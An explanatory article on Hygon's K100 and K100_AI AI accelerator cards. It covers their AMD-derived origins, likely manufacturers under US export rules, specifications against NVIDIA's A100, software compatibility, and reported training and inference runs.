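# The Hygon K100 (Shensuan-2): A Chinese AI Accelerator

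## What is the K100, and who designs and makes it?

The K100 is an accelerator card for servers, a circuit board that takes over heavy arithmetic from a computer's main processor. It is used for scientific simulation and artificial intelligence. The Chinese company Hygon designs the card's chip, which belongs to the second generation of its DCU (Deep Computing Unit) line. That generation reached the market in 2023. A variant for AI work, the K100_AI, is sometimes sold under the name of Sugon, a server maker and Hygon's largest shareholder. Hygon has no factory of its own, and it mentions outside manufacturers in its reports to investors without naming them.

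### What an accelerator does

A server's main processor, the CPU, has a few dozen cores that run long, branching sequences of instructions. An accelerator is much less flexible. Its chip contains many copies of one block of arithmetic hardware, called a compute unit, and these units run the same short program on different pieces of data. This suits neural networks because nearly all their work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and the chip can calculate each entry of the result separately. The CPU copies the data into the accelerator's own memory, starts the program on the accelerator and collects the results.

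Arithmetic speed is measured in TFLOPS, trillions of floating-point operations per second, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number format. An FP64 number uses 64 bits and holds about sixteen decimal digits, which scientific simulation often needs. AI needs far less precision. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits each (BF16 has fewer digits but a wider range), while FP8 and the whole-number format INT8 use 8. Using fewer bits usually allows more operations per second, so the same card can be much faster in INT8 than in FP64.

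For a chatbot, memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can move to and from the card's memory, often matters more than arithmetic speed. To produce one token, a word or piece of a word, a language model has to read all its weights. A model with 7 billion weights in FP16 fills 14 gigabytes, so at 1,000 gigabytes per second a single user waits at least 14 milliseconds for each token, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Engineers call this delay time per output token (TPOT) and the wait before the answer begins time to first token (TTFT). Bandwidth depends heavily on the type of memory. HBM, which sits in stacks beside the chip, is faster than GDDR6, which sits on the board and is easier to buy.

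Developers first wrote most AI programs for CUDA, the programming platform of the American chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's rival AMD has an open alternative, ROCm, whose programming interface, HIP, closely mirrors CUDA. Hygon's package of compilers and libraries, DTK, is compatible with HIP.

In its annual report for 2025, Hygon (海光信息) defines the DCU as a coprocessor based on a GPGPU architecture, meaning a graphics processor that does general-purpose computing. For AI purposes, then, the DCU is a GPU under Hygon's own name for it. Hygon is not entirely consistent about what DCU stands for, but the annual report expands it as "Deep-learning Computing Unit".

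### Hygon and Sugon

Hygon was founded in October 2014 and is mainly a CPU company. Its CPUs run software written for x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD processors. Until 2021, they brought in all of its product revenue. The company has grown fast since then, and its revenue reached 14.4 billion yuan in 2025, up 57% from 2024.

Sugon owned 32.10% of Hygon before the company's share sale and 27.96% after it, according to Hygon's August 2022 stock-market listing announcement (海光信息, 2022). Investment companies owned by the city of Chengdu held another 17%. Despite this stake, Sugon had nominated only one of Hygon's eleven directors, and Hygon declared that it had no controlling shareholder.

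The Shanghai Stock Exchange asked Hygon at length whether Sugon, a minority shareholder on paper, ran the company in practice, and whether former Sugon employees among the shareholders were acting on Sugon's behalf. 海光信息 (2022) answered in March of that year that these employees had resigned of their own accord and that no side agreement existed. The career histories in the reply show that a good part of Hygon's technical leadership came from Sugon. Liu Xinchun, Yang Xiaojun and Zhang Panyong, three of the seven people Hygon names as its core technical staff, all left engineering or research posts at Sugon in 2016 to join the young company. Sugon answers to the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

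In June 2025 海光信息 (2025) published a plan to absorb Sugon through a share swap, which the two companies abandoned that December.

### Three generations

Hygon names its DCU generations Shensuan-1, Shensuan-2 and Shensuan-3 (深算, roughly "deep computing"). The first is the 8100 series, used in cards named Z100. Hygon told the exchange that DCU sales began in the second half of 2021. They totaled 239 million yuan that year, about a tenth of the company's revenue.

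Hygon released Shensuan-2, the second generation, between July and September 2023, according to a stock analyst. The analyst's note on the third-quarter results, *毛利率提升驱动利润增长，产品持续更新迭代* (2023), reported the release and said customers were already using the product commercially. The earlier note on the half-year results, *盈利能力大幅提升，深算二号发布在即* (2023), announced in its title that the release was imminent. This timing is consistent with the summary of Hygon's 2022 annual report, published in April 2023, in which 海光信息 (2023) listed Shensuan-1 as the DCU on sale and both Shensuan-2 and Shensuan-3 as under development.

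According to the third-quarter note, Shensuan-2 also has more than double the performance of Shensuan-1. The note doesn't specify a number format or test, so the claim is hard to use.

In the product descriptions of its 2022 and 2025 annual reports, Hygon refers to the "8000 series" and its various models but does not mention the K100 or K100_AI. Those descriptions therefore do not confirm the pairing of the K100 with Shensuan-2, though it is standard usage and nothing contradicts it.

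The same gap makes it hard to confirm that the BW1000, a later Hygon card, is Shensuan-3, as Chinese trade coverage commonly claims. The timing fits, since the brokerage analysts 陈, 李 and 王 (2025), in *海光信息*, still described Shensuan-3 as in development and going well in January 2025, and a new flagship card after that date would naturally carry the new chip. But the product description in the 2025 annual report does not break the 8000 series down by generation, so the identification is only probable.

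### What came from AMD

Hygon built on processor technology from AMD, which licensed it to two joint ventures in Chengdu under a partnership the companies formed in 2016. AMD owns 51% of the first, Haiguang Microelectronics, and 30% of the second, Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design. Hygon owns the rest of both. The first company handles production and may sell only to the second, which sells to customers. AMD receives a one-off licence fee, a royalty on sales, and its share of the profits.

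AMD licensed GPU technology as well, although accounts of this deal usually concern CPUs. In 海光信息's reply to the exchange, Hygon explains that the joint ventures split their gross profit 1 to 4.35, in proportion to the fees each owes for what it calls the "CPU and GPU" licence. The first company owes 71 million dollars and the second 309 million, for a total of 380 million. AMD had valued the 2016 deal at 293 million. The difference might reflect GPU technology that the partners added later, but that is a guess, and Hygon does not split the fees between the two kinds of chip.

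The same passage shows that the first DCU went through these joint ventures. When DCU sales began in 2021, DCUs had a lower margin than the CPUs, so the production company had to receive about 65% of DCU revenue to keep the profit split at 1 to 4.35. Its share of overall sales had been 30 to 40%. Commercially, Shensuan-1 was therefore a product of the AMD partnership, and Hygon wrote in its listing announcement that its technology originates in AMD's licence.

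The hardware supports the same conclusion. Hygon lists up to 64 compute units and in-package high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its DCU of that time. AMD's Instinct MI60, from 2018, also has 64 compute units and HBM.

On 24 June 2019, the US Commerce Department put Hygon on the Entity List, its register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, and AMD stopped its technical support. Hygon kept the right to use what it had already licensed and says it developed all later products itself. In its questions, however, the exchange referred to a growing performance gap between Hygon's successor products and AMD's.

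Hygon's software identifies the K100 as gfx928, a code in the format AMD's compilers use for GPU designs, such as gfx906 for the MI60 and gfx908 for the MI100 of 2020. The leading 9 marks the same broad family, and AMD's public compiler has no gfx928, so Hygon presumably assigned the number itself. The code is good evidence that Hygon built its compiler on AMD's and that the K100 executes a closely related instruction set. It is poor evidence about the circuits, because two chips with quite different designs can run the same instructions, as Intel's and AMD's CPUs have done for decades.

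The other clue is that a hardware record on the benchmark site Geekbench lists 120 compute units for the Hygon card, the same number as AMD's MI100. The dates count against the K100 being an MI100 under another name. AMD launched the MI100 in November 2020, about seventeen months after it cut off support to Hygon, so Hygon cannot have received the finished design through the partnership in the ordinary way. AMD could have handed over early plans before June 2019, but no document shows that it did. Hygon could just as well have enlarged its 64-unit design to a similar size, because both companies were extending the same family of chips under similar limits of area and power.

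Hygon most likely developed the K100 itself from GPU technology that AMD licensed before mid-2019. The AMD origin is almost fully documented for Shensuan-1, but for Shensuan-2 it is inferred from the instruction set and the lack of any sign that Hygon started afresh.

AMD may still profit from the K100. For 2022, Hygon (海光信息) recorded 216 million yuan in intellectual-property fees to a related party, and it forecast up to 325 million for 2023. Hygon withholds the party's name as a trade secret, calling it only "Company G", but a royalty to AMD would fit the description.

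### Who manufactures it

Hygon designs its chips and pays other companies to produce the wafers, package the chips and test them. The identities of these companies are the least documented detail of the K100, and most confident statements about them are inferences.

A process node, given in nanometres, identifies a generation of chip manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean denser, more efficient chips. Hygon's second-generation server CPU, the 7285, is a 14-nanometre part, and Hygon's prospectus lists Shensuan-1 at 7 nanometres. Neither Hygon's annual-report summary nor the analysts' notes on the launch give a node for Shensuan-2. Seven nanometres or close to it is a reasonable but unconfirmed assumption, because a company is unlikely to move a successor with twice the performance to an older process.

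At this node, the possible manufacturers are TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and SMIC in mainland China. The American company GlobalFoundries made Hygon's early CPUs, but it gave up on 7-nanometre production in 2018 and could no longer take Hygon's orders after the Entity List decision.

American export law then narrows it further, in two steps. The 2019 listing covered Hygon, both Chengdu joint ventures and Sugon. Hygon (海光信息) says the listing restricts it from buying or selling controlled goods with a high proportion of restricted American technology. A wafer from a Taiwanese or Korean factory did not automatically fall into that category. Hygon reported that the listing did cause trouble with trial production runs, chip-design software and ready-made circuit blocks from outside suppliers, and it had not managed to renew some of its software licences. It was fairly relaxed about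 the circuit blocks, because the ones it had bought had no expiry date and Chinese suppliers had begun to offer replacements. Between 2019 and 2022, the rules would still have allowed TSMC or Samsung to manufacture for Hygon, and Shensuan-1 went on sale in the middle of that period.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department closed this route. It extended its control to chips made anywhere in the world with American tools or software, if the customer is one of 28 Chinese organisations it singled out from the Entity List. The 28 include Hygon, the two joint ventures and Sugon, so Hygon could not avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary. Because every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, TSMC and Samsung now needed a licence to make any DCU, and stated US policy was to presume refusal.

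Shensuan-2 came out about nine to eleven months later. One possibility is that TSMC or Samsung produced the wafers before the rule took effect and Hygon sold from stock. The timing is feasible, since a chip spends many months in production, packaging and testing before its release, but the stock would eventually run out. The other possibility is that SMIC made the wafers. The rule as written applies to SMIC too, because it also uses American machines, but the US government has far less power over a Chinese manufacturer that it had already put on the Entity List in 2020. SMIC was also capable of the work by then, as shown by the 7-nanometre-class SMIC processor in the phone that Huawei launched in August 2023.

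Another argument for TSMC is that it made AMD's MI60 and MI100, so a design descended from AMD's would have been easiest to produce there. There is little evidence for Samsung beyond its ability to make chips at this node. If the K100 is still in production, SMIC is the most plausible manufacturer of the recent units, and early and late cards may come from different factories. A laboratory could probably identify a K100's manufacturer by opening the chip and measuring its transistors.

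## What are its specifications, and does it match NVIDIA's A100 on paper?

The K100_AI does not match the A100, NVIDIA's main data-centre accelerator of 2020. On paper, it has about 63% of the A100's FP16 speed, 46% of its memory bandwidth and 80% of its memory. The public figures for the plain K100 are too unreliable for a comparison.

Hygon does not appear to have published a full data sheet for either card, so nearly every number comes from people who bought, ran or wrote about them. The most complete list is in the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), by a team at HSW Group that trained an image generator on the cards. The Institute of High Energy Physics (IHEP) in Beijing gives a per-card speed for its K100_AI servers. Tsinghua University specified the K100_AI's memory, power and connection to the CPU in its requirements for a server purchase. *异构计算卡DCU平台部署qwen2.5-instruct-7B*, a user's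 post about running a small language model, describes a server with eight K100s.

The remaining source, *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), is second-hand. Li, Liu and colleagues collected figures for both cards while designing a unit for measuring computing power, and they warn that public sources conflict. None of the ten servers they tested contained Hygon cards.

The A100 column below gives NVIDIA's ratings for the 80 GB PCIe version, which plugs into a server slot as the K100_AI does. They exclude sparsity, a feature that doubles the A100's advertised speeds under special conditions.

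| | K100 | K100_AI | A100 80 GB PCIe |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | unknown | unknown | 9.7 TFLOPS (19.5 with matrix units) |
| FP16/BF16 | unknown; 24.5 TFLOPS FP16 in Li and colleagues is doubtful | 196 TFLOPS (*JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report*; IHEP, FP16 only); 192 (Li and colleagues) | 312 TFLOPS |
| INT8 | unknown | unknown | 624 trillion operations per second |
| Memory size | 64 GB (*异构计算卡DCU平台部署qwen2.5-instruct-7B*); 32 GB (Li and colleagues) | 64 GB (all sources) | 80 GB |
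| Memory type | unknown; HBM2 in Li and colleagues is doubtful | disputed: HBM3 (*JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report*), HBM2 (Li and colleagues); probably GDDR6 | HBM2e |
| Bandwidth | unknown | 896 GB/s (*JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report*); 896–1,200 (Li and colleagues) | 1,935 GB/s |
| Host link | unknown | PCIe 4.0 (Tsinghua University, Li and colleagues); PCIe 5.0 x16 (*JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report*) | PCIe 4.0 x16 |
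| Card-to-card link | unknown | unknown | 600 GB/s between two cards |
| Power | 280 W in Li and colleagues is doubtful | 400 W (Tsinghua University); 300–350 W (Li and colleagues) | 300 W |

The disagreement over the host link may not be real. PCIe 5.0 is twice as fast as 4.0, but a 4.0 card works in a 5.0 slot, so the JuZhou team may have listed the specification of its servers rather than that of the card.

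### Two cards that listings confuse

The K100 entry in Li and colleagues' list probably describes the wrong generation. *国产 CPU+DCU龙头，AI算力国产化势不可逆* (任, 2024), a note for the brokerage Huafu Securities, gives the same two figures, 24.5 TFLOPS in FP16 and 32 GB, for Shensuan-1. They also fit that chip's design. AFOX lists a card built on the first-generation 8100 with 64 compute units. If each unit does 256 FP16 operations per cycle, as in AMD's MI60, then 64 units at 1.5 GHz reach 24.6 TFLOPS. Shensuan-2 has more than double the performance of Shensuan-1, so it is unlikely to have the same speed and memory.

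Other listings are less reliable. EvoKernel's *海光 DCU K100* describes a 600-watt, third-generation Hygon card with 96 GB of HBM3, 2,400 GB/s of bandwidth and 96 compute units, none of which matches what the operators report. A block of text appended to the user's post gives the K100 40 GB of HBM, although the post itself is about 64 GB cards. Sources therefore list four different memory sizes for the K100, and only the 64 GB figure comes from somebody using the cards.

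Even the JuZhou team mixes the names, writing "K100" in its specification table and "K100 AI" elsewhere. The table's figures of 196 TFLOPS and 64 GB match IHEP's for the K100_AI, so they almost certainly belong to that card.

It is therefore unclear what Hygon changed for the AI variant. Li and colleagues' list implies eight times the FP16 speed and twice the memory, but that is more likely the difference between Shensuan-1 and the K100_AI. The name suggests that Hygon favoured lower-precision formats, perhaps at the expense of FP64. No reliable FP64 and FP16 rates for both the K100 and K100_AI are public to confirm this.

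### Where 196 TFLOPS comes from

An accelerator's peak speed is the number of compute units, times the operations each can do per clock cycle, times the number of cycles per second. Real programs never reach this speed because they never keep every unit busy on every cycle.

The first of these numbers is 120 for the K100_AI, from the Geekbench (2024) record mentioned earlier. Somebody uploaded it on 3 July 2024 from a server with two 64-core Hygon CPUs, and it also shows 64 GB of memory and a maximum frequency of 1,400 MHz. If each unit does 1,024 FP16 operations per cycle, the peak depends on the clock:

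- At 1.6 GHz, 120 × 1,024 × 1.6 billion = 196.6 TFLOPS.
- At 1.4 GHz, 120 × 1,024 × 1.4 billion = 172.0 TFLOPS.

The figure of 1,024 operations per unit per cycle is an assumption, but a good one. It matches AMD's MI100, which is rated at 184.6 TFLOPS in FP16 with 120 units at 1,502 MHz. Hygon's chip has the same number of units and a closely related instruction set. If its top speed were 1.4 GHz, each unit would have to perform about 1,167 operations per cycle to reach 196 TFLOPS, which would be unusual because designers usually build such hardware in powers of two.

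No public document gives the 1.6 GHz clock, which is inferred from the published figure of 196.6 TFLOPS. A chip with 128 units at 1.5 GHz would also reach that figure, so it might describe a full version of the design with eight more units than the cards have. The Geekbench card might also have had a lower clock limit than others because of its firmware or power setting. Until someone publishes the clock of a K100_AI running at full load, 172 TFLOPS is a reasonable lower estimate, at 55% of the A100.

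The record's overall score of 76,160 doesn't help verify the 196 TFLOPS figure, because Geekbench doesn't measure the large matrix multiplications on which that figure depends. Its tests include image blurring, face detection and particle physics.

The K100_AI also differs from the MI100 in BF16 speed. AMD rates the MI100 at 92.3 TFLOPS in BF16, half its FP16 speed, whereas the JuZhou team gives 196 TFLOPS for the K100_AI in both formats. If that figure is right, Hygon's compute unit is not an exact copy of the MI100's. BF16 speed matters because developers usually train language models in that format.

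There is no good basis for guessing the K100_AI's INT8 speed. The A100 runs INT8 at twice its FP16 speed, and the same ratio would give the K100_AI about 392 trillion operations per second. But AMD's product page lists the MI100's INT8 speed at half its FP16 speed.

### HBM3 or GDDR6?

The JuZhou team lists the K100_AI's memory as 64 GB of HBM3 at 896 GB/s, but the type is almost certainly wrong, because HBM3 is much faster than that. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms, lists NVIDIA's H800 with 80 GB of HBM3 at 3,350 GB/s. Scaled down to 64 GB, the same memory would deliver about 2,680 GB/s, three times the K100_AI's figure. Even the older HBM2e is nearly twice as fast as the K100_AI's memory. *LEONARDO* (2023) describes the Italian supercomputer of that name, whose GPUs each have 64 GB of HBM2e in four stacks. Each stack has 1,024 data lines running at 3.2 gigabits per second,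 which gives 1,638 GB/s across all four.

GDDR6 fits both the bandwidth and the capacity. A 512-bit bus running at 14 gigabits per second per line, a common GDDR6 speed, carries 7,168 gigabits, or exactly 896 gigabytes, per second. The same bus serves sixteen 32-bit channels, and two 2 GB chips on each channel give 64 GB. Hygon also had a practical reason to choose GDDR6, which is easier to buy than HBM and needs no specialised packaging.

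The match is not proof, however, because slow HBM2 could provide the same bandwidth. Four stacks have 4,096 lines, which carry 896 GB/s at 1.75 gigabits per second each. NVIDIA's V100 had a similar configuration, with 16 GB of HBM2 rated at 900 GB/s (NVIDIA, 2017). Li and colleagues list HBM2 for the K100_AI, and AFOX lists 64 GB of HBM2 on 4,096 lines for its first-generation card, so Hygon may well have had access to such stacks.

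GDDR6 still seems more likely, because there would be little reason to buy four 16 GB stacks of HBM and run them at the speed of a 2017 product. No public document from Hygon or a server maker confirms which type of memory the card uses.

Memory bandwidth matters more to users of the card than memory type, but the evidence for 896 GB/s is thin. The figure comes from the JuZhou team and the lower end of Li and colleagues' range. At the upper end of that range, 1,200 GB/s, the K100_AI would have 62% of the A100's bandwidth instead of 46%.

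### What the gap with the A100 means in use

The K100_AI's memory bandwidth, 46% of the A100's, matters most when a language model writes an answer for one user, because the chip has to read all the model's weights for each token. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB in BF16. At 896 GB/s, one K100_AI can read those 14 GB 64 times per second, so it can produce at most 64 tokens per second for that user. The A100's limit is 138. Storing the weights in INT8 would halve the model to 7 GB and double both limits.

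When a card serves many users at once, it can read each weight once and apply it to every user's next token. A BF16 weight takes up two bytes and needs two operations per user, a multiplication and an addition, which makes one operation per byte per user. At its peak, the K100_AI can do about 219 operations for each byte it reads, and the A100 about 161, so arithmetic becomes the limit at about 219 simultaneous users on the K100_AI and 161 on the A100. This estimate ignores the considerable memory traffic for each user's conversation, but it shows that the K100_AI has less memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than the A100.

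The gap is narrower in training and in reading a prompt, where the card processes many tokens together and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Processing a 1,000-token prompt with the same 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 trillion operations. At peak speed, that takes 71 milliseconds on the K100_AI and 45 on the A100.

The K100_AI comes closest to the A100 in memory size. Without leaving room for working data, its 64 GB can hold a BF16 model of just under 32 billion parameters, compared with 40 billion for the A100.

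Larger models have to be split across cards, which then exchange results constantly. NVIDIA sells a bridge that connects two A100 PCIe cards at 600 GB/s, compared with about 64 GB/s for K100_AI cards if they can only communicate through a PCIe 4.0 slot (both figures count both directions). The K100_AI may be faster, since 任 puts Shensuan-1's card-to-card link at 30% of the A100's, or roughly 180 GB/s, and Hygon would have had little reason to drop the link.

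The K100_AI is also less efficient on paper. At Tsinghua's figure of 400 watts, it does slightly less than half as much FP16 arithmetic per watt as the A100. At 300 watts, the low end of Li and colleagues' range, it does 63% as much per watt.

### The trap in IHEP's table

IHEP's own hardware list gives 196 TFLOPS for each K100_AI and 625 for each A800, a version of the A100 that NVIDIA made for China with a slower card-to-card link but the same arithmetic hardware. By these figures, the K100_AI has 31% of the A800's speed, half the share calculated above.

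The A100's 625 TFLOPS figure assumes sparsity; its ordinary, or dense, rate is 312. NVIDIA's chips from the A100 onward can skip half the multiplications if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which doubles the peak rate. Developers have to prune a model into this pattern first, and most don't. NVIDIA still uses the doubled figure in its marketing. The datasheet for its eight-GPU server, the DGX A100, lists 5 petaFLOPS for AI, which is based on 625 TFLOPS per GPU.

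In slides from August 2025, Hygon (海光信息) uses the A100's dense peak of 312 TFLOPS, marked "non-sparse", to estimate how long GPT-3 would take to train. Tsinghua University required at least the same 312 TFLOPS at FP16 in a purchase specification that fits the A100 80 GB without naming it.

The K100_AI's 196 TFLOPS is very probably a dense figure as well, since it matches the MI100's dense rate per unit. IHEP therefore compares one card's dense speed with another's sparse speed. It does the same with NVIDIA's L40, a cheaper card with GDDR6 memory, which it lists at 362 TFLOPS. The L40's dense rate is 181 TFLOPS, so on paper the K100_AI is slightly faster, although IHEP's list shows the L40 as nearly twice as fast.

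### How the K100 came to be compared with the A100

Claims that Hygon's accelerators are in the A100's class have drawn on at least two generations of chip. In May 2024, 任 estimated that Shensuan-1 would reach "over 40%" of an A100's performance and repeated the earlier analyst's claim that Shensuan-2 has twice the performance of Shensuan-1. Together, these figures put Shensuan-2 above 80% of an A100.

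That calculation doesn't hold up, because neither percentage is tied to a number format. In FP16, 任's figure of 24.5 TFLOPS for Shensuan-1 is 8% of the A100's dense rate, not 40%, and the K100_AI's 196 TFLOPS is eight times that figure. His table leaves the A100's FP16 cell empty, so readers could not notice the mismatch. The 40% seems to be an overall judgement based on several specifications, including memory capacity and bandwidth, which are about half the A100's, so it can't be used to calculate the K100_AI's speed.

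In December 2025, 方 (2025) reported in *海光信息（688041）* that Shensuan-3 had entered the market that year, but the note's performance table still compared the older Shensuan-1 with foreign GPUs.

Hygon and Sugon have shown a few measured comparisons without naming the card tested. In its 2025 slides, Hygon reports that a DCU trained PtychoNN, a neural network for reconstructing X-ray images, at 12 steps per second, compared with 18 for an A100. That is 67% of the A100's speed, close to the 63% expected from the K100_AI's FP16 rating. But the DCU was over 90% busy and the A100 only 60%, so the A100 had much more unused capacity. The slides mention the K100_AI only once, as the A100's replacement in training a language model for physicists, and give no speed for it.

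In August 2024, Sugon compared a Chinese accelerator with an A800 in two runs of DeePMD, a program that simulates molecules using a neural network. The Chinese card was faster in one run (2.67 seconds to 3.10) and slower in the other (2.70 seconds to 1.78). Two runs of a few seconds each are limited evidence, and Sugon had worked with the customer to optimise the program, but the results do show how much the comparison depends on the workload.

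The most recent comparison is probably about a different chip. In June 2026, the technology news site Ubergizmo (2026) described a "new" Hygon DCU with HBM and fast interconnects as a direct competitor to the A100, but didn't name the model. That month, Mujtaba (2026) also wrote in *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon* that Hygon was presenting its "latest" GPUs, an unlikely description of the K100, whose generation was released in 2023. The BW1000 fits the description better. It has 64 GB of HBM2e, according to *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend for Fourier-Bessel Particle-in-Cell Simulations* (2026), which reports on a plasma simulation run on the card.

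## Can it run software written for NVIDIA chips, and how has it performed?

The K100_AI can run a lot of software written for NVIDIA chips if someone rebuilds it from source code with Hygon's tools. It can't run programs that exist only as machine code for an NVIDIA GPU. Two teams have published detailed accounts of using the card, one to train an image generator and the other to serve a large language model. Both had to fix a good deal of software first. Nobody appears to have published a test comparing a K100 with an NVIDIA card on the same task, so the K100's speed relative to an A100 is unknown.

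### From a PyTorch call to the card

Most AI researchers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source Python framework. A PyTorch program accesses an NVIDIA GPU through a module named torch.cuda, and it can use the same name on a DCU. *曙光超算互联网平台SCNet之国产异构加速卡DCU*, a July 2024 user's guide to Sugon's cloud platform SCNet, shows the usual check for a GPU, torch.cuda.is_available(), returning True on a Hygon card. The guide doesn't give the card's model number, but its 64 GB of memory and the "AI" in its label fit the K100_AI.

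The name torch.cuda is left over from AMD's adaptation of PyTorch to ROCm, which kept the interface and replaced the layers underneath. The DCU build behaves the same way. When a program multiplies two matrices, for example, PyTorch's compiled core calls a HIP library, which picks a kernel (a small program that many compute units run at once) to suit the matrices' size and number format. The HIP runtime queues the kernel, the driver passes it to the card, and the compute units execute machine code that Hygon's compiler produced for the gfx928 instruction set.

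In its August 2024 conference talk, Sugon listed the DTK libraries that replace NVIDIA's. For matrix multiplication, rocBLAS or hipBLAS replaces cuBLAS. MIOpen replaces cuDNN for neural-network operations, and RCCL replaces NCCL for communication between cards. All the listed DTK libraries have the names of AMD libraries, which is further evidence that the software came from AMD.

None of this works with the ordinary PyTorch download for NVIDIA cards. The SCNet guide warns that PyTorch versions not adapted to the DCU get no acceleration from it. New versions of DTK come out each April and October, and SCNet supplies packages built for each one.

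### Source code and finished programs

Sugon's slides show one C++ program compiled in two ways. NVIDIA's compiler turns it into a binary, a file of machine code, for NVIDIA GPUs, and the DTK compiler turns the same source into a different binary for the DCU. This source compatibility lets developers maintain one set of source files, but they need a separate build for each kind of chip. DTK does not provide binary compatibility, so a program built for an A100 can't simply be copied to a K100_AI server and run. If a software company sells only NVIDIA binaries, its customers can't run the software on the DCU until the company makes a DCU build.

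Source compatibility also depends on the CUDA version. In August 2024, Sugon said DTK could directly compile functions from CUDA 10.2 and 11.8. NVIDIA had released CUDA 12 in December 2022, so newer code could call functions that those versions lacked.

Sugon also listed 18 programs and customer codes that had compiled and passed testing, including the molecular simulators Amber and GROMACS and software from a Sinopec oilfield. The list is decent evidence that the method works on large, real programs. It doesn't show how often the method fails, because Sugon chose the entries, and it doesn't include speeds.

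### What breaks

Installing Python packages on a DCU can cause conflicts when the standard installer, pip, automatically installs their dependencies, probably because it may replace the DTK build of PyTorch with the ordinary one. The SCNet guide tells users to turn off automatic dependency installation and look for missing packages in a developer forum or a folder on the platform.

With the right packages installed, ordinary commands can work. In *SCNet 双DCU异构卡vllm推理部署DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite-Instruct*, a user ran a small programming model on two 64 GB DCUs using the normal start command for vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. The monitor showed 83% of the memory in use but only 3.3% of the computing capacity, which the user thought was rather low. One reading is not a benchmark, but it shows that a model can load and answer while using very little of the card's computing capacity.

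Kernels are a harder problem, because programmers tune them to a particular chip. An NVIDIA GPU executes threads in groups of 32 and a DCU in groups of 64, so settings that suit one may waste capacity on the other. The clearest measurements come from the plasma simulation mentioned earlier, which Fan, He and colleagues ran on a newer Hygon card, the BW1000. The team, led from the National Supercomputing Center in Zhengzhou, had to move a simulator called FBPIC to the DCU. FBPIC's kernels were in Python and relied on a compiler called Numba, whose developers no longer maintain its ROCm version. HIP's similarity to CUDA did not help with Python kernels, so the team rewrote the main ones in C++.

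The new kernels gave correct results on a standard test. The DCU's largest error against the exact solution was 7.410%, close to the original code's 7.408% and within the permitted 8%. The kernels were slow at first, taking 149 milliseconds per simulation step with FBPIC's original thread settings. The team reduced this to 113 milliseconds by choosing new settings for each kernel. The paper's headline speedup, between 1.32 and 1.54 times, compares the new code with the old code when both run on NVIDIA's V100, so it doesn't show that the DCU is faster than the V100.

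Sugon gained even more from tuning Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its engineers rearranged data in memory and merged operations, which cut the waiting time on an unnamed Chinese card from 4.52 seconds to 2.33.

Number formats can also stop a model from working or make it much more expensive to run. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 language model with FP8 weights. In *海光部署deepseek参考【待测试】*, the blogger 海持 reproduces deployment notes that have DCU users convert the weights to BF16, which doubles their size. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the converted weights take up about 1,342 GB, and the notes specify 32 cards with 64 GB each. The FP8 weights alone would fit on 11. The conversion suggests that the K100_AI could not compute in FP8, at least with the software of the time, although the A100 can't either. The K100_AI also needs two extra communication settings, according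 to the notes. The title marks the notes as "to be tested", so they are better evidence of the software's requirements than of a working service.

### Training an image model on 224 cards

The largest documented AI training run on the K100_AI produced JuZhou 1.0, a model that generates images on a phone. Its main network has 385 million parameters. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report*, published by the HSW Group team in June 2026, describes three stages of training. The batch size is the number of images the whole cluster processes before each weight update.

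| Stage | Image size | K100_AI cards | Batch size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training on ImageNet | 256 × 256 | 224, in 56 servers | 114,688 | 30,000 |
| Training on 9 million images with Chinese captions | 512 × 512, rising to 1024 × 1024 | 224, in 56 servers | 2,688 | 150,000 |
| Distillation | 1024 × 1024 | 160, in 40 servers | 960 | 10,000 |

Distillation here means training the model to produce an image in 4 rounds of refinement instead of 28. The batch sizes imply 512 images per card in the first stage, 12 in the second and 6 in the third, as the images got larger and took up more memory.

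The team started with a PyTorch package from the vendor, but it could not train the model properly. Training involves a forward pass, which produces an output, and a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change to reduce the error. These changes are called gradients, and every operation in the network needs its own code to calculate them. On the K100_AI, some operations had no supported backward pass and others gave numerically different results. A missing backward pass stops the program, but a slightly wrong gradient is more dangerous because training can continue for days and produce a bad model without any error message.

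The team worked with Sugon's engineers to patch the faulty operations and check the gradients through the whole network. It also upgraded the software to support two common libraries, transformers and accelerate, and optimised the attention and convolution code for the card. Four Sugon employees are listed among the report's contributors.

The next problem was the network between servers. Each card calculates gradients from its own share of the images, and all the cards have to combine their results before the next step. With 385 million weights, each card has about 0.77 GB of gradients to share, at 16 bits per gradient. The team found that this traffic caused significant delays across 56 servers. It used InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network that moves data between machines with little work for their CPUs, and computed the text and image encodings in advance so that the cards did not have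 to repeat them.

According to the team, the cluster then maintained "high throughput", but the report doesn't give images per second, utilisation or training time, so the run could have been efficient or very wasteful. The training time alone would be enough for a rough estimate of utilisation. The report lists 1.16 trillion operations for the main network, presumably for one pass over a full-size image, and training typically takes about three times as many. The second stage processed 403 million images. If all of them had been full-size, 224 cards running at their peak rate would have needed about nine hours. Utilisation would therefore be at most 30% if the stage actually took 30 hours, and at most 10% if it took 90.

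The quality of the finished model is better documented. It scored 0.70 on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the objects, colours and positions specified in the prompt. SDXL, a well-known model with 2.6 billion parameters, scored 0.55. The team ran these evaluations on NVIDIA V100s to compare all models on the same hardware. The scores are therefore good evidence that the K100_AI cards produced sound weights, but they don't show how fast the cards generate images.

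The claim of independence from NVIDIA covers only training and distillation. Another model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, generated the 9 million training images, on hardware the report does not identify.

### Serving DeepSeek V4 Flash

The best speed measurements for the K100_AI come from *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (Chen, Mi and colleagues, 2026). The team, mostly at Pazhou Laboratory in China, built MetaInfer, an AI agent that adapts language models to hardware, and used it to get DeepSeek V4 Flash running on the card.

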